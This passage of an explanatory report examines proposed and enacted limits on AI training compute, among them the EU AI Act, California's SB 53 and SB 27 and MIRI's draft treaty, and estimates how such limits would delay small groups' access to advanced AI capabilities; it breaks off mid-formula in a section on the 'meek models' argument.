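# Limits on large AI training runs and what they would mean for small groups

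## Training compute, and why large training runs can be seen

A training limit is a rule that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to adopt one and to require inspections of AI chip clusters big enough to exceed it. Such a rule would bind only the few companies that can build the most advanced systems. But one argument for it is that it would also limit what individuals, criminal groups and small firms can do, because they get most of their AI capability from models, methods and chips that came out of very large projects. Whether that is right depends largely on how much computation an advanced model takes, who can pay for it, and how easily anyone else would notice.

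### Training, weights and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. In training, a computer feeds the network text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough that the network can write programs and answer questions. Developers then train it further on sample answers, and by trial and error on set tasks, until it is usable as a product.

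Training produces a file of weights. Running the finished model is called inference. The network takes in a user's text and does its calculations once for each token it produces, without changing the weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed.) A simple rule gives the total to a good approximation:

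training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the rule is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta, an American company, published the numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters in use.

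Developers pay for all this arithmetic because the return is fairly predictable. Researchers have found by experiment that as a model's size, training data and compute grow together, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve. These regularities are called scaling laws. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error (roughly a tenth in early measurements on language models), so the gains continue, but each one takes ten times as much compute as the last. The laws describe average prediction error and don't predict which skills will appear at which point. Still, the link to ability is strong enough that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts compute among the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, all else being equal. In practice, methods often differ, and better ones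 get more out of the same compute.

### The frontier in 2026

The fullest public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of models, chips and data centres. It estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Training compute at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, dated November 2026. If that trend has held, the largest runs of late 2026 are above 10²⁷ FLOP, though developers now seldom publish how much compute they use.

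These figures cover only the final run, which follows many smaller experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that those experiments took most of the computing OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024. Someone who knew exactly what to do could therefore reproduce a frontier model with much less computing than its developers used, which matters a good deal once methods leak.

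*The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on the same institute's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive single training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That figure includes only part of the hardware's cost, in proportion to how much of its working life the run used. Owning the hardware costs far more. Epoch AI put the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion and its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts. At the time, the data centre had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

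Analysts measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. New Carlisle is no longer the largest known site. According to Epoch AI, the largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The record in September 2024 was 100,000. Companies also spread their work over several sites. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across its sites, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and drawing 1.9 gigawatts, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. It has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

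Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's stock of AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The stock is growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs have grown faster than that, so the biggest ones must be using a rising share of the world's chips, or using them for longer. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Firms that do not train frontier models therefore hold a great deal of computing power, which they could rent to someone who wanted to train one.

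### What each budget buys

Rental prices give a rough idea of who can train what. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At the lower price, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The budgets below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

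| Actor | Budget for one run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 | 1/100,000 |
| Small group | $3 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 | 1/300 |
| Company | $100 million | 5 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 | 1/10 |
| Frontier developer | $1 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 170,000 | about equal |
| State | $10 billion | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 million | 10 times |

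Using the advertised price lowers every compute figure by about a fifth. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which chips do about twice as fast, raises the figures again. Both corrections are small compared with the gaps between the levels. A small group with $3 million can buy 1/300 of the compute used to train Grok 4, and an even smaller fraction of the compute used for whatever frontier developers have trained since.

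GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six. With the same few million dollars, a small group can now rent five times that much compute. It could therefore match what was once a frontier training run even if nobody had improved the methods since.

For the largest training runs, the constraint is the supply of chips rather than money. No known site has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a state with $10 billion could not rent one and would have to find the chips. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The same page puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2. That is some 100,000 H100-equivalents,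 which could do roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, not far below the compute used to train Grok 4. China can therefore train on this scale at a single site, while most other states would depend on foreign suppliers.

### Many chips to train, a few to run

A single H100 would take about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Finishing in ninety days would take about 12,000 of them, and Meta used up to 16,000. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the network, and after every step, which takes seconds, the chips have to combine their updates so that the next step starts from the same weights. This requires very fast links, so the chips are usually placed close together in one building or on one campus.

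Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, since no parameters need adjusting afterwards. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which an H100 could in principle do in a few thousandths of a second. The main constraint is memory. At one byte per parameter the weights take up 405 gigabytes, so they fit on a single server with eight H100s, which has 640. A model that would cost about $70 million to train at the October rental price can therefore run on a machine that rents for about $22 an hour. The largest models of 2026 need more chips per copy, but still a tiny fraction of the number used to train them.

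Running one copy of a model takes little compute, but serving a billion users takes enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. This makes inspection harder, because a huge data centre may be training a new model or just answering questions. A small group needs only one copy or a few, so if it can get the weights, the factor of 300 is no longer an obstacle.

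### Why governments can find and count compute

Anyone who wants to govern AI has to control one of its inputs, which are usually listed as data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, argue that compute is the easiest to control because it has four properties that the other two lack.

A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, with the power supply and cooling to match. Epoch AI, which has no legal power to inspect sites, already tracks dozens of named data centres month by month using satellite images, building permits and similar sources. Its list shows Meta's Prometheus going from 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 760,000 in late May 2026. This is good evidence that outsiders can detect projects whose owners don't mind being noticed, but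 much weaker evidence that they could detect one whose owners tried to hide it. A satellite image can also show that a site is big enough for a forbidden run, but not what its chips are computing. The smallest runs can't be detected this way at all. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so the small group's 500 chips need half a megawatt, about as much as 400 American homes.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep it from someone. A chip is a physical object, so a buyer who is refused one cannot download a copy. The United States has relied on this since October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, though some chips have still been smuggled in.

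Third, compute is quantifiable. The number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time gives a ceiling on the training they can have done. Colossus 2, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed above, could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in ninety days. A clever idea or a good dataset has no comparable unit. But chips do more operations per second on less precise numbers, so a rule has to state which precision it means, and Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

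Finally, very few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs those that supply over 66 per cent of the AI computing power in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but it does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Google, Amazon and AMD design. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the special memory used in them. TSMC and the memory makers depend on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government with these firms' cooperation would know where most new chips went. It would know less about the roughly 20 million chips that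 the main designers had already shipped by the end of 2025, and even less about Huawei's, which come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6 per cent of chips in 2025.

None of this applies to the other ingredients. Once a developer publishes a method, everyone has it and the developer still does too, so there is nothing to take back. Datasets and model weights can be copied just as easily. At full 16-bit precision, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

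Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls to protect privacy. They warn that some narrow models could be dangerous even with little compute, and that other safeguards would have to address those risks. Under their scheme, nobody would inspect the small group's 500 chips, and a limit could affect the group only through what it gets from larger projects.

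## How a limit on training runs would work

A training limit would forbid any run that uses more than a set amount of compute. No government has adopted one. Several governments have laws with reporting thresholds based on training compute, but a developer whose model passes one may still train it if it does the required testing and disclosure. The most detailed proposal for a training limit would ban any run that uses more than about 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute, which is low enough to stop some small groups as well as the large developers.

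### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then take measures against risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold. The Act counts more compute than most published estimates do, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. Those estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data.

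Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) does not list these duties among them. If the Commission shut a developer out of the European market, the developer could still keep training its model and sell it elsewhere.

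President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first rule anywhere to use a compute threshold. It required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the American thresholds now in force are in state law.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public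 bodies the power to check their claims. Moses notes that Californian law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to SB 53, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

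Training runs that reach these thresholds cost far more than a small group can afford. At the October 2026 rental price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million and 10²⁶ about $190 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts this as an advantage, because regulators can concentrate on the riskiest models without burdening small companies, universities and individuals. The EU imposes some lighter duties at a lower threshold. Its guidelines generally treat a model that generates text as "general-purpose" once its training exceeds 10²³ FLOP. A small group that spent $3 million on such a model and sold it in Europe would have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it would not need permission to train the model.

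### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with actual prohibitions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Its leaders argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. The treaty would delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also reduce the danger of misuse by criminals and terrorists, but they did not design the limits around that danger.

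The draft limits training compute as a second-best substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. To stop developers from lowering their count by using less precise arithmetic, the draft uses either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report it before starting, estimate its size and give officials supervised access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block it. They would also check that it used only methods on an approved list, because the agreement restricts research into better methods. During training,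 officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though officials could grant exemptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. This limit is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expected models trained with mid-2025 methods to become dangerous, and left a margin because better methods would produce more capable models with the same compute. They describe these numbers as guesses that need further study.

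A stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which includes fine-tuning and any other training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. No treaty could take back the copies people have downloaded, so this one would forbid people to improve them with a large amount of further training.

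Limits on training would do little if anyone could hide a large cluster, so the draft restricts clusters too. Chips would count as a cluster if they were in the same place, had fast links between them or worked together on one job. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, the way people already use cloud computing.

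The rule would exempt two ordinary eight-chip servers but cover three in the same building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would affect very few hobbyists. It would still be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body under the council could change the thresholds immediately if waiting was a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Lowering a limit permanently would therefore need the consent of both countries, even if a discovery had made small training runs much more dangerous.

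### How the numbers fit together

The cluster rule would make a forbidden run very slow on hardware that inspectors never see. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 per cent of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, manage

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

At this speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years. The costs below use the October 2026 rental price.

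| Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it | Time on 16 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 18 days | $19,000 |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | $190,000 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on all training | 5 years | $1.9 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: systemic-risk duties | 50 years | $19 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports | 500 years | $190 million |

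Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent efficiency. On either set of assumptions, the cluster rule works much better for enforcing the 10²⁴ ceiling than for enforcing the approval threshold. In less than three weeks, someone with two servers could finish a run large enough to need approval. In six months (or about ten weeks on the faster assumptions), they could use up the 10²³ FLOP that the draft allows for improving an existing model. Scher and colleagues accept that people could cross the lowest threshold on undeclared chips, but argue that models of that size have so far appeared harmless, though they would want someone to keep checking that this remains true. Faster chips would not loosen the rule, since a chip with twice the speed of an H100 counts as two.

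This agreement would directly constrain the small group with $3 million. Its budget buys 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the ceiling. Its 500 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and it would need the approval of two governments for any run costing more than about $19,000. An individual with $10,000 could still spend all of it on training without approval. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, would not regulate computing on the group's scale.

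Both could also keep using existing models. Llama 3.1 405B runs on eight H100s, half the number the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. So the agreement would take away very little that small groups have now. It would mainly stop them from training larger models of their own and from getting better ones from larger developers.

### Higher caps, slower growth and fewer buildings

Other proposals would slow the largest developers without directly restricting small groups. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to cap training compute and the speed at which a finished model runs. An appendix to his essay *Keep the Future Human* gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model. That training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It was above every known run when Aguirre published it in early 2025, but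 if the trend Epoch AI reports has continued, the largest runs have since passed it.

The speed cap equals about 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. MIRI's draft has no such cap because it concentrates on stopping new training. Much of the enforcement would happen in the chips themselves. Chapter 8 of Aguirre (2025) describes hardware that connects only to approved chips, or stops working once its user has done a licensed amount of computing. A small group would stay far below both caps. With $3 million, it could do a training run about 1/600 of the permitted size.

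In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, but it is recommending this "Plan A", not predicting it. Companies in several countries keep building stronger systems, slowly and in view of one another. All AI research becomes public so that governments can see what everyone is doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Small groups would wait longer for the strongest models, but they could read about every new method as soon as the large developers did. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would try to stop anyone from developing many of those methods.

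Two of the scenario's writers, Dean and Larsen (2026), have since proposed a limit on how companies divide their computing, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each frontier company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, a company cuts the share used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and raises the share used to serve customers to 51 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested much stricter limits in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. They would reserve at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work whose code and results the company publishes, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. One alternative they list would bar companies from using a model to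 automate AI research until some time after its training ends, perhaps nine months.

A company could accept a limit on the share of its computing used for capabilities work more easily than a ban, because its chips would stay busy and earning money. But the amount of capabilities work could still grow as the company added chips. If a company cut this work from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing, and its stock of chips then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be back to the original amount in about sixteen months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount steady. Sorting the jobs is also difficult, and Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown without extra measures.

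This scheme would not cover small groups, but they would benefit from it as customers. Companies would use the chips they took off research to serve customers, so there would be more capacity to run existing models, and prices would probably fall. However, the models on sale would improve more slowly.

Some campaigners would rather stop construction of new data centres in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue against this on behalf of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They expect companies that can't build in America to spend the money on better algorithms or to build abroad. To show what better algorithms can do, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training GPT-2 may once have cost $43,000 and that an equivalent model now costs $73. Part of that fall came from cheaper computing,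 but a good deal of it came from better methods.

Existing data centres are an even bigger problem for the proposal. In ninety days, Colossus 2 alone could supply about ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, so a freeze on construction would still allow runs much larger than any known one. The freeze would slow the growth in run size after that.

Leahy and Alfour's other objection is that a ban in one country amounts to unilateral disarmament, because computing power has military and economic uses and China would have no reason to follow. They prefer an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of going first, but it means nothing happens until the United States and China both want it. A construction ban would not make any use of AI illegal for a small group, though the group might pay more to rent chips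 if the supply grew more slowly.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

Some of the pressure for a slowdown now comes from inside AI companies. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The passage that Lifland and colleagues quote includes no request for a particular limit.

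President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Congress has not passed either of two bills that would restrict AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled one that month, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna planned the other, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violations (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026).

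Trump and President Xi of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. The Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither side announced a limit on training. An agreement like the one MIRI proposes, which depends on American and Chinese inspectors working together, is still a long way off.

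The proposal closest to a binding limit is in California, where state lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, but the main bill, SB 27, is milder than that description suggests. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of computing that the largest developers spend on frontier research and development, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that work. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, and its penalties are civil fines. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

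Congress could still override it. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Newsweek reported in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though nobody has formally introduced the draft.

SB 27 would apply only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They think it might, optimistically, gain about a year. They worry most that a company could move its automated research to models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which neither of the bill's rules covers and which keep getting more capable as methods improve.

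They also point out that startups could do AI research with the large developers' models, with no waiting period and without using up anyone's share. They fear that the results would get back to the large developers. The same exemption would let a small group keep using the best commercially available models to improve its own.

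## Why a limit at the top would hold down what small groups can do

A small group that uses a large developer's model to improve its own benefits from training it could never have paid for. The argument that a limit on the largest developers would also hold back small groups depends on this benefit and has five steps.

1. New general-purpose capabilities appear first in the largest projects, because they take more compute than anyone else can buy.
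2. Small groups get these capabilities later, and mostly from the large projects. They download or steal weights, train their own models on a stronger model's answers (distillation), copy published methods, and rent chips that manufacturers developed for much bigger customers.
3. A training limit would stop the large projects from producing more capable models.
4. Small groups would then have little new to inherit. They would have to make further progress themselves, with a tiny fraction of the money.
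5. They would therefore get new capabilities much later than they otherwise would.

There is good evidence that the size of a training run matters most at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, came from training compute and how much from better methods. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent. Over the period, methods that spread through the whole field made training about 7.5 times more efficient, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

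That last figure is shaky because it relies on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run. But compute was still the main factor when the researchers left such estimates out. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding the ten they had data for made compute somewhat less important, so the finding may fit the models of late 2026 less well.

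### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities spread from large projects to small ones. In their model, a developer turns money into computing operations and then turns the operations into performance:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ is the amount of compute that a given sum buys, which depends on hardware prices, and fₐ is the performance that a developer gets from that compute, which depends on methods. Both improve over time. The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

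This has two results, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so everyone's level rises, including that of the largest investors. Small developers can therefore keep reaching levels they once couldn't afford without ever catching up with the largest investors.

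In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to, then the company and eventually the individual. By the time the company has X, the large investor may already have a more dangerous capability, Y. Heim and Pilz call the time between a large developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to others the critical period, and they want governments to use it to prepare defences.

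In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and that people use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax these assumptions. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. These investors have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost no such detail about GPT-4 in 2023, so its methods could spread only through leaks, staff who changed jobs and independent rediscovery.

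Releasing a model's weights has the opposite effect, because everyone else can then use the model without paying to train it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. The critical period can therefore be much shorter than the time a small group would need to train such a model itself.

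A training limit would hold back the large investor, so Y might not appear for a long time. But it would not stop the access effect, because X would still get cheaper every year if methods and chips kept improving. Pilz and colleagues make this point about a voluntary pause by leading developers, which they think would work only while few others could build the dangerous models. The number of people able to build them would grow during a long pause, and preventing that might take worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute. Even then, they doubt that anyone could fully control the spread.

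Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large project. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 in the same year. A run of that size costs about $200 at October 2026 rental prices, and MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone do one without telling the authorities. The inheritance argument is much weaker for specialised models like this, though Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

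### How long a small group would have to wait

The access effect can be turned into a rough waiting time. Suppose that a capability takes C FLOP to train with today's methods, and that a group's budget buys B FLOP. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed by a, and cheaper hardware multiplies the compute the group can buy by h. After t years the group can afford the training run if

C / aᵗ = B × hᵗ

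Moving the growth terms to one side gives (a × h)ᵗ = C/B, and taking logarithms gives the wait:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(a × h)

A group with $1 million that rents H100s for $2 an hour, a round figure somewhat below the October 2026 price, gets 500,000 chip-hours. At 40 per cent of the chip's peak speed, that is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the capability needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount used to train Grok 4, the group is short by a factor of about 700.

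According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, methods now improve about threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37. Together these give a yearly gain of 4.11 times, so a 700-fold gain takes ln 700 / ln 4.11, or about 4.6 years. Rahman assumes that the yearly factors would be 1.5 and 1.06 under MIRI's proposed agreement, and the same gain would then take about 14 years.

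| Budget | Compute it buys (FLOP) | Wait at present rates | Wait at slowed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 × 10²¹ | 7.9 years | 24 years |
| $1 million | 7 × 10²³ | 4.6 years | 14 years |
| $100 million | 7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |

At present growth rates, a group with a hundred times as much money gets the capability only about three years sooner. The growth rates matter more than the budget. The slowed rates are a guess that Rahman, who works at MIRI, settled on after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose is meant to stop progress in methods and chips completely, but Rahman thinks a slowdown is more realistic.

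Most of the extra wait comes from slower progress in methods. If that rate fell to 1.5 while hardware kept improving at its present rate, the $1 million group would wait about nine years. If only hardware slowed down, the group would wait less than six years. So a limit on training runs that left research alone would lengthen the wait only if most of the better methods come from large projects. Large projects probably produce many of them, since they can afford experiments that nobody else can, but universities and small companies also find better methods. Hardware progress is even less likely to slow down by itself, because chipmakers would keep improving their manufacturing for phones and ordinary computers.

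The formula is in some ways too generous to the small group, because it assumes that the group uses its compute as efficiently as a frontier developer and gets the run right the first time. Mertens and colleagues estimated that all ten of the major developers they studied got more out of their compute than small developers did. The estimates ranged from 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft. At present rates, a 2.3-fold disadvantage would add about seven months to the wait, and a 60-fold disadvantage would add nearly three years. Fogelson and colleagues also cite research showing that many improvements in methods help large training runs more than small ones, in which case a small group would gain less than threefold a year.

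But the formula also ignores inherited models, which is a much larger error. For example, a capability might need 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, about ten times the probable size of the largest runs of late 2026. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year and methods keep improving threefold, a large developer will have that capability in about ten months. If someone then releases an equally capable open-weight model within a year, the $1 million group will have it in less than two years.

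If the group had to train the model itself, it would wait nearly seven years at present rates and about 21 at the slowed rates. So ending inheritance would by itself add about five years to the wait in this example, and slower progress in methods and chips could add as many as 14 more. These numbers are rough, but they show how a limit on the largest projects could delay a group far too small for the limit to affect directly.

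### The "meek models" objection

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argue that the returns to compute diminish so strongly that "meek" models, which are trained or run on small budgets, will end up almost as good as the best ones, however much the large developers spend. If they are right, small groups need large projects less than the inheritance argument implies.

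Their model starts from a scaling law for loss, the technical name for a model's prediction error:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

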